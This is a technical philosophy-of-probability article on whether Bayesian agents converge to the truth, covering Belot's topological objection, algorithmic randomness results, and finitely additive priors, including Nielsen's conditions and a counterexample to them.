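The first rule excludes the prior of someone who is sure that a coin is fair, since the sequences in which half the tosses land heads form a meagre set. The second has stranger consequences, because the sequences in which the fraction of ones converges to any limit form a meagre set. To see this with the game, suppose the record has $n$ digits. The second player adds $9n$ ones, which takes the fraction to at least 0.9, and then $90n$ zeros, which takes it to at most 0.1. If the player does this on every turn, the fraction never converges.

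Anyone who follows the second rule must therefore be certain, before seeing any data, that the long-run frequency does not exist. That is a much more extreme opinion than the one Belot complains about. Cisewski and colleagues propose judging modesty instead by whether new facts can bring rival scientific opinions into agreement. This is a reasonable aim for a scientific community, but it does not settle whether a single agent may doubt her own long-run success.

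Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot never proposed these rules. Belot complains that Bayesianism forbids a certain kind of modesty. This complaint implies only that the modesty should be permissible. On their reading, the argument needs only the premise that an agent may sometimes give positive probability to a comeagre failure set. They argue that Huttegger misreads Belot in the same way, by taking him to say that comeagre sets should have positive probability.

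They compare Belot with Bruno de Finetti, who held that a rational person may regard a lottery over all the integers as fair. De Finetti did not claim that anyone must, so showing that some people have good reason to think such a lottery unfair would not refute him. Similarly, the fair-coin example refutes the claim that people must be modest, but not the claim that they may be.

This reading fits Belot's text and makes the argument harder to answer. No countably additive prior gives its own failure set positive probability. Adam Elga showed that merely finitely additive probabilities can, but Gong, Kadane and colleagues object in *Deceptive Credences* (2021) that such probabilities can converge to certainty in a falsehood.

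But the weaker premise still needs support. Nielsen and Stewart say that the argument will not be fully convincing until someone explains when and why confidence should follow topological size. The game suggests when it might. The second player knows the agent's prior and can add as many digits as it takes to mislead her, so a comeagre failure set means that an opponent with these powers can always defeat her. This gives her a reason for doubt if she may be facing such an opponent, but much less of one if the digits come from a machine whose output does not depend on her beliefs.

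She could include an opponent in her prior, as she did with the single trap, but not an opponent who succeeds against that very prior. If Belot's complaint has merit, it is because someone might reasonably fear such an opponent.

### Questions on which success is typical

To examine how often probability and topology conflict, Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, sorts questions by complexity and asks whether the success set is comeagre. The positive results assume that the prior gives every finite string positive probability.

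| What data can do | Example | Success set |
|---|---|---|
| Finite data settle the question | Is the tenth digit a 1? | Every sequence |
| Finite data can confirm it | Does a 1 ever appear? | Comeagre |
| Finite data can refute it | Are all the digits 0? | Comeagre |
| A guesser can eventually stop at the right answer | Is there exactly one 1? | Comeagre |
| A guesser can eventually stop at "yes" if it is true, but may never stop if it is false | Are the digits eventually all 0? | Depends on the prior, and may be meagre |

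Suppose the question is whether a 1 ever appears in a binary sequence. Every sequence except 000… contains a 1, and once it appears, the agent's posterior probability that the answer is yes is exactly 1 from then on. She can fail to converge to the truth only on 000…, and she does so if she gives that sequence prior probability zero.

The other comeagre cases work similarly. A theorem of René Baire implies that, for any question in the first four rows, finite data settle the answer on a comeagre set of sequences. On such a sequence, the posterior from any prior that gives every finite string positive probability reaches the right answer and stays there. For $Z$, finite data do not settle the answer on any sequence.

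The condition on the prior matters even for the simplest questions. An agent who is certain that the first digit will be 1 has no sensible posterior if it is 0, and half of all sequences begin with 0.

Zaffora Blando also proves that, for any prior a computer can calculate, every level of complexity from that of $Z$ upwards contains a question with a meagre success set. The proof uses a different kind of failure from Belot's. The agent considers whether the data sequence is random by the standards of her own prior, in a sense made precise below. She gives the answer "yes" probability 1 at the start and after every finite string, so she is right on exactly the random sequences, which form a meagre set.

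So the conflict is common among complicated questions, but it has more than one source. An agent can fail because she keeps changing her mind, like the agent with the machine, or because she never changes it, like the agent in this proof.

Zaffora Blando also identifies sequences that guarantee success on some questions but not on others. A sequence is *1-generic* if it has every property that a computer could confirm from finite data and that no finite part of the sequence rules out. The 1-generic sequences form a comeagre set, and on each of them the agent learns the answer to every question that a computer could confirm or refute from finite data. But the agent with the machine on $Z$ fails on these same sequences. For every $j$, a computer can confirm that her posterior has swung at least $j$ times, and no finite string rules this out, so her posterior swings forever on every 1-generic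 sequence.

### Random sequences and guaranteed success

Lévy's law implies that the success set has probability one, without specifying which sequences belong to it. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* gives an answer for agents with *computable* priors, meaning that a computer can calculate the probability of every finite string to any accuracy.

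The answer uses the theory of algorithmic randomness, in which a sequence is random if it passes every statistical test of a certain kind. For *Schnorr randomness*, a test is a list of sets whose probabilities are computable and shrink to zero at a known rate. If a sequence belongs to one of these sets, a computer can confirm this from finite data. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every set on the list. *Kurtz randomness* is weaker and requires only that the sequence have every property of probability one that a computer can confirm from finite data.

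Whether a sequence counts as random here depends on the agent's prior. For the agent with the machine, 000… is random because she gives it probability 1/3. The sequence with ones at positions 4, 13, 31, 67 and so on is not random for her, because a short program prints it and she gives it probability zero.

The main theorem concerns non-negative quantities that a computer can approximate from below and whose prior mean it can calculate. An example is the indicator of "the string 111 appears before the string 000" under a fair-coin prior. Among Kurtz random sequences, the posterior means of all these quantities converge to their true values exactly on the sequences that are Schnorr random. If one of these sequences is not Schnorr random, the posterior means of many of the quantities may still converge to their true values, but at least one does not.

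$Z$ is too complicated for this theorem to apply, but we can check directly that the posterior of the agent with the machine converges to the truth about $Z$. It fails to converge only if, infinitely often, a run of zeros is nearly as long as the whole record before it. The probabilities of such runs are computable and have a finite sum, so a Schnorr random sequence contains only finitely many of them. She therefore learns whether $Z$ is true on every Schnorr random sequence.

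Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, use these results against sceptical arguments about convergence, and argue that computable priors model limited reasoners more realistically. The results do answer one worry, that an agent gives probability zero to an arbitrary collection of inconvenient sequences. The sequences she neglects all fail a test that, given her prior, she should expect them to pass.

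They do not answer Belot's topological objection, because the random sequences can still form a meagre set. Since the prior determines which sequences are random, the theorem also gives no assurance to someone who thinks the prior may be wrong.

### When a computer can say how long to wait

An agent might also want to know how much data she needs. A *rate of convergence* for a given sequence and quantity is a function that takes a margin of error and returns a number of observations after which the estimate stays within that margin. If the rate is computable, a program can produce this number.

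For the quantities in the main theorem, *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* proves that a computable rate exists on every Schnorr random sequence that is *computably dominated*. A sequence is computably dominated if every function computable from it eventually stays below some computable function. On other Schnorr random sequences, one can compute a rate from the whole infinite sequence, but someone still collecting data has only a finite part of it. The paper leaves open whether these sequences always have a computable rate.

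The theorem guarantees a computable rate for computably dominated sequences and leaves open whether other sequences have one. Under a fair-coin prior, the computably dominated sequences have total probability zero, so the agent is certain that her data will not be one of them. Even when a computable rate exists, the theorem does not identify a program that computes it.

There may be no computable rate of convergence for a wider class of quantities, those that a computer can approximate from below but whose mean it may be unable to calculate. For these quantities, convergence to the truth requires a stronger form of randomness, called density randomness. The paper constructs a case in which, on every density random sequence, the estimates of some such quantity converge to the truth but have no computable rate. The proof builds the halting problem into the quantity, so that a program that computed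 the rate could be used to decide which computer programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this.

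## If probability is only finitely additive

The proofs so far have used countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of a countable union of exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians accept this rule only for finite unions. A probability that is additive for finite unions but not for all countable ones is called *merely finitely additive*. With such a prior, the posterior can fail to converge to the truth even on a simple question.

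### A 1 that could come at any time

Suppose a machine prints zeros and ones, and an agent gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis $A$ that it prints only zeros. Conditional on $A$ being false, she has a uniform distribution over the positive integers for the position of the first 1. Each position must then have probability zero, because enough copies of any positive number add up to more than 1. Countable additivity rules out such a distribution, because the probabilities would sum to zero instead of 1, but finite additivity allows it. Conditional on $A$ being false, the agent is therefore certain that a 1 will appear, but for every $n$ she is also certain that it won't appear in the first $n$ digits.

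After $n$ zeros, her posterior is

$$P(A \mid n \text{ zeros}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/2 \times P(\text{delay} > n)} = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/2} = \frac12.$$

Her posterior probability for $A$ is still 1/2 after a billion zeros. If a 1 appears, she correctly rejects $A$. But if $A$ is true, her posterior stays at 1/2 forever, even though the infinite record determines that $A$ is true. Before seeing any data, she assigns probability 1/2 to this failure.

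Suppose instead that the delay is $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. The chance of a delay longer than $n$ is $2^{-n}$, and the posterior after $n$ zeros is $1/(1+2^{-n})$. It reaches 0.999 after ten zeros and tends to 1.

A uniform delay over the first $N$ integers gives a posterior of $1/(2 - n/N)$ for $n$ up to $N$. This is 2/3 when half the possible times have passed and 1 when all of them have. A larger $N$ makes the posterior take longer to reach 1, but under a uniform delay over all the positive integers it stays at 1/2 for every $n$.

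### Where the proof fails

The proof of Lévy's law replaced $A$ with an event $B$ that depends on only finitely many observations and almost always agrees with $A$. No such $B$ exists here. For every $n$, the agent is certain that the first $n$ digits will be zeros, so any event that depends only on those digits has probability 0 or 1, and in both cases it disagrees with $A$ with probability 1/2.

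To find $B$, the proof assumes that finitely many events on a countable list account for nearly all the probability of their union. That fails for the event "a 1 appears", which is the union of "the first 1 comes at time 1", "the first 1 comes at time 2" and so on. Any finite number of these events have total probability zero, but their union has probability 1/2.

The agent's posterior is still a martingale, with expected value 1/2 at every stage. But its limit is 1/2 if $A$ is true and 0 if $A$ is false, which gives an expected value of 1/4. Countable additivity would rule out this gap, because it ensures that when a bounded sequence converges almost surely, its expected values converge to the expected value of its limit.

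### The dispute over the axiom

De Finetti rejected the axiom because it rules out treating a lottery over all the integers as fair. It allows only lopsided opinions, such as the geometric distribution above, which gives ten of the infinitely many tickets 99.9% of the probability. The usual foundations of subjective probability also don't require the axiom. Stinchcombe notes in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (1997) that Leonard Savage's postulates for rational choice imply finite additivity but not countable additivity.

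One argument for countable additivity uses bets. An agent who gives every ticket in a countably infinite lottery probability zero should be willing to promise, for nothing in return, to pay £1 if a particular ticket wins. If she makes this promise for every ticket, she is certain to lose £1. De Finetti allowed only finitely many bets at once, and no finite set of these promises guarantees a loss. *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* objects that, under de Finetti's theory of fair bets, the argument from infinitely many bets requires additivity over collections of every size, including uncountable ones. This would rule out even a uniform prior for a coin's heads probability, since each single value has probability zero.

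Stinchcombe describes two further problems for agents who violate the axiom. They may be indifferent between an act and another that is better whatever happens. For example, a prize of £$1/k$ if ticket $k$ wins de Finetti's lottery always pays something, but its expected value is zero because the prize is almost surely smaller than any given positive amount. They can also become *money pumps*, who accept a series of trades that together lose money.

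One can reject the lottery without accepting countable additivity. In *Beyond Finite Additivity*, Howson (2024) defends a different rule that also prohibits the lottery, and leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity.

Juhl and Kelly (1994), in *Realism, Convergence, and Additivity*, examine the role of countable additivity in arguments that science finds the truth. They describe a coherent agent who fails to learn a simple universal hypothesis on uncountably many sequences, although a trivial method always succeeds. The agent gives the set of these sequences probability zero, but this guarantee "hinges on the axiom of countable additivity".

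For an example of such a failure, let the hypothesis be that every odd-numbered digit is 0. An agent thinks that if the hypothesis is true, the even-numbered digits are fair coin tosses. If it is false, she thinks each even-numbered digit is 1 with probability 0.9, and the first $n$ odd-numbered digits are all 0 with probability $1/(n+1)$. Suppose that the odd-numbered digits are in fact all 0 and that 90% of the even-numbered digits are 1. Her posterior for the true hypothesis then tends to 0, because the evidence against it from the even digits grows exponentially, while the evidence for it from the odd digits grows only linearly. Someone who believed the hypothesis until a 1 appeared in an odd position would be right. The agent dismisses these sequences using the strong law of large numbers, whose proof needs countable additivity.

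The machine also shows that countable additivity is more than a technical convenience. Under this axiom, the agent must believe that if a 1 is coming, it will probably come before some particular time. Without that belief, a run of zeros would be no evidence that the zeros will continue, so a critic can fairly ask why the agent should hold it.

### Doubt without the axiom

Belot complained that Bayesians are not allowed to doubt their own eventual success. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, replies that this complaint does not apply to Bayesians who reject countable additivity, since they can coherently give failure a positive probability. Elga adds that dropping the axiom does not make Bayesianism more open to the charge of being too subjective.

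In Elga's example, the hypothesis $H$ is that the long-run frequency of ones is 0.9. Gong and colleagues point out that the agent becomes certain of the wrong answer about $H$ with probability 1. We can get the same behaviour from two kinds of coin. A "rising" coin gives 1 with probability 0.1 until some toss and with probability 0.9 from then on. A "falling" coin does the reverse. The agent assigns each kind probability 1/2 and treats the time of the change as uniformly distributed over the positive integers.

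After any finite record, she is certain that the change has not happened yet. If she sees mostly ones, she concludes that the coin is a falling coin that has yet to change, and that $H$ is false. If a rising coin changes at toss 1,000, the ones catch up with the zeros at around toss 2,000, and her posterior for $H$ then tends to 0, although $H$ is true. With a falling coin, she becomes certain that $H$ is true when it is false.

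This also makes her a money pump. She will pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if $H$ is true. A trader who sells her the ticket, and buys it back as soon as she values it at 1p or less, almost surely gains at least 49p. If the coin is rising, she eventually sells back a winning ticket for 1p or less. If it is falling, the ticket is worthless, so the trader gains at least 49p whether or not she sells it back.

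Nielsen and Stewart extend Elga's reply to every comeagre failure set. They mix an ordinary prior with a merely finitely additive one that gives every comeagre set probability 1. Gong and colleagues reply that this makes the agent certain of falsehoods too. For example, the hypothesis that the running frequency of ones keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 is a comeagre set, so the finitely additive part gives it probability 1, while a typical ordinary prior gives it probability 0.

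The finitely additive part also gives probability 1 to every initial segment of one particular sequence. Once the data depart from that sequence, the posterior depends only on the ordinary prior, and the hypothesis has posterior probability 0 from then on. If the finitely additive part has weight 0.1, the agent therefore gives probability 0.1 to the event that the hypothesis is true and she becomes certain that it is false.

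Gong and colleagues argue that this is not modesty. She cannot tell false certainty from true certainty, so she acts on both the same way, and her earlier doubt never affects a decision.

Their objection applies to these priors, but not to every agent who gives up the axiom. The agent with the all-zeros machine stays at 1/2 when she fails, so she is never confident of a falsehood, though she does fail to learn something that the trivial method would learn. Cisewski and colleagues give a version of Elga's example in which the posterior for $H$ also stays at 1/2, whatever the data.

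### Nielsen's two conditions

Some merely finitely additive priors do lead to the truth. Nielsen (2019) proposed an answer to the question of which ones in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, and published a revised version in the *Journal of Philosophical Logic* in 2021. The answer concerns *almost-uniform* convergence, which requires that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there be an event $E$ with probability below $\varepsilon$, outside which the posterior converges uniformly. So for every margin $r > 0$, there is a stage after which the posterior is within $r$ of the truth on every record outside $E$. The same $E$ must work for every $r$.

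Under countable additivity, almost-sure convergence implies almost-uniform convergence, by Egorov's theorem. Without countable additivity, almost-sure convergence may imply little about any finite stage. Suppose a machine is certain to print a 1 eventually, at a time uniformly distributed over the positive integers. The indicator of "no 1 so far" almost surely tends to 0, but at every stage it equals 1 with probability 1.

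Nielsen assumed that every finite string has positive probability and claimed that the posterior converges to the truth almost uniformly, for every event, exactly when the prior meets two conditions:

- **Approximation.** For every event $A$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some event that finitely many observations decide disagrees with $A$ with probability below $\varepsilon$.
- **Countable additivity on conditional hitting times (CHT).** For every event $A$ and every threshold $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the posterior of $A$ ever exceeds $\delta$ is the sum, over all $n$, of the probability that it first does so at stage $n$.

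Approximation provides the event $B$ in the proof of Lévy's law. Under CHT, Ville's inequality covers the whole infinite future, so the probability that the posterior of $A$ ever exceeds $\delta$ is at most $P(A)/\delta$. The all-zeros example violates both conditions. For instance, the agent's posterior for "a 1 appears" first exceeds 0.9 when a 1 appears, and the probability of this happening is zero at each stage but 1/2 overall. Some finite strings have probability zero in this example, but mixing in a fair coin would give them all positive probability without restoring either condition.

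Nielsen also proved that approximation alone is equivalent to convergence to the truth in probability.

### Why the two conditions are not enough

Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe showed in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (September 2026) that Nielsen's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Nielsen's proof fixes $\varepsilon$ and the margin $r$ before choosing the exceptional event, so a different margin may need a different event. Under countable additivity, one can choose events for the margins 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on with probabilities small enough that their union has probability below $\varepsilon$, but under finite additivity alone the union may have probability 1.

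Their counterexample uses the sequences $d_1, d_2, \dots$, where $d_k$ has a single 1, at position $k$. The prior is a mixture of two parts. The ordinary part puts the first 1 at position $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. After that 1, it continues with fair coin tosses with probability $\eta_k$, and otherwise with zeros forever, which gives $d_k$. The fractions $\eta_k$ depend on how many times 2 divides $k$:

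| Position $k$ of the first 1 | $\eta_k$ |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 1/2 |
| 2, 6, 10, 14, … | 1/3 |
| 4, 12, 20, 28, … | 1/4 |
| 8, 24, 40, 56, … | 1/5 |

The table continues this way forever. The finitely additive part is a lottery over $d_1, d_2, \dots$ in which every set of tickets has probability 0 or 1 and every finite set has probability 0. Khan and colleagues choose the lottery so that a set has probability 1 if it contains all but finitely many members of all but finitely many rows. They obtain the lottery from an *ultrafilter*, a collection of "large" sets whose existence follows from a weak form of the axiom of choice.

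The hypothesis that the sequence contains at least two 1s is false on $d_k$, but its posterior is exactly $\eta_k$ when the 1 appears at position $k$. The lottery has no effect at this point because it gives probability zero to a first 1 at any particular position.

The agent can keep these errors below 0.3 from some stage onwards by putting the members of the first two rows beyond some large $k$ into the exceptional event. These members have probability zero under the lottery, and she can make their probability under the ordinary part as small as she likes by choosing $k$ large enough. She can keep the errors below 0.1 by doing the same with the first nine rows. But an exceptional event that works for every error margin must contain all but finitely many members of every row, and such an event has probability 1 under the lottery. Its total probability is therefore at least the lottery's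 weight in the prior, so convergence is not almost uniform.

The prior still satisfies CHT, which concerns one threshold at a time. For any threshold $\delta$, the lottery gives probability 1 to the positions with $\eta_k \le \delta$. The ordinary part gives each $d_k$ positive probability, so once the 1 has appeared on $d_k$, the posterior of an event that excludes $d_k$ never exceeds $\eta_k$. The prior also satisfies approximation, and its posteriors converge to the truth almost surely.

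### What survives and what remains open

The error also removed the support for some of Nielsen's other results. Khan and colleagues found a separate mistake in the proof that uncountably many merely finitely additive priors converge almost uniformly. That proof relied on finitely additive probabilities that differ from the fair-coin distribution but agree with it on every open set, and none exist. The result is still true, and Khan and colleagues prove it by replacing the fractions in the counterexample with ones that tend to zero in the ordinary sense, such as $\eta_k = 1/(k+1)$.

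They also give another proof that approximation does not imply CHT, using a mixture of the lottery and a fair coin. If the true sequence is $d_k$, the agent attributes its 1 to the coin, because the lottery gave that position probability zero. She becomes certain that another 1 will follow, and stays certain however many zeros she sees.

It remains open whether approximation and CHT together always imply almost-sure convergence. CHT alone implies it for mixtures like those in the counterexample, provided the countably additive part gives the all-zeros sequence probability zero. Nielsen's claim that CHT can hold without approximation no longer has a valid proof, and nobody has settled whether it is true. It is also unknown what further condition would restore the characterisation of almost-uniform convergence, though it would have to control all thresholds at once.

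A condition equivalent to almost-sure convergence is also missing, but Khan and colleagues show that it cannot be countable additivity. They take the mixture of the lottery and the coin and add a countably additive part that gives every $d_k$ positive probability. For example, the lottery can have weight 1/2, the coin and the new part can have weight 1/4 each, and the new part can give $d_k$ probability $2^{-k}$. After a 1 at position $k$ and $m$ further zeros, the agent's posterior for $d_k$ is then $1/(1+2^{-m})$, which tends to 1, so she no longer ends up certain of a falsehood on $d_k$.

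Although this prior is only finitely additive, its posteriors for every event converge to the truth almost surely. They equal the posteriors that a countably additive prior gives to the same event, possibly with the all-zeros sequence added to or removed from the event.
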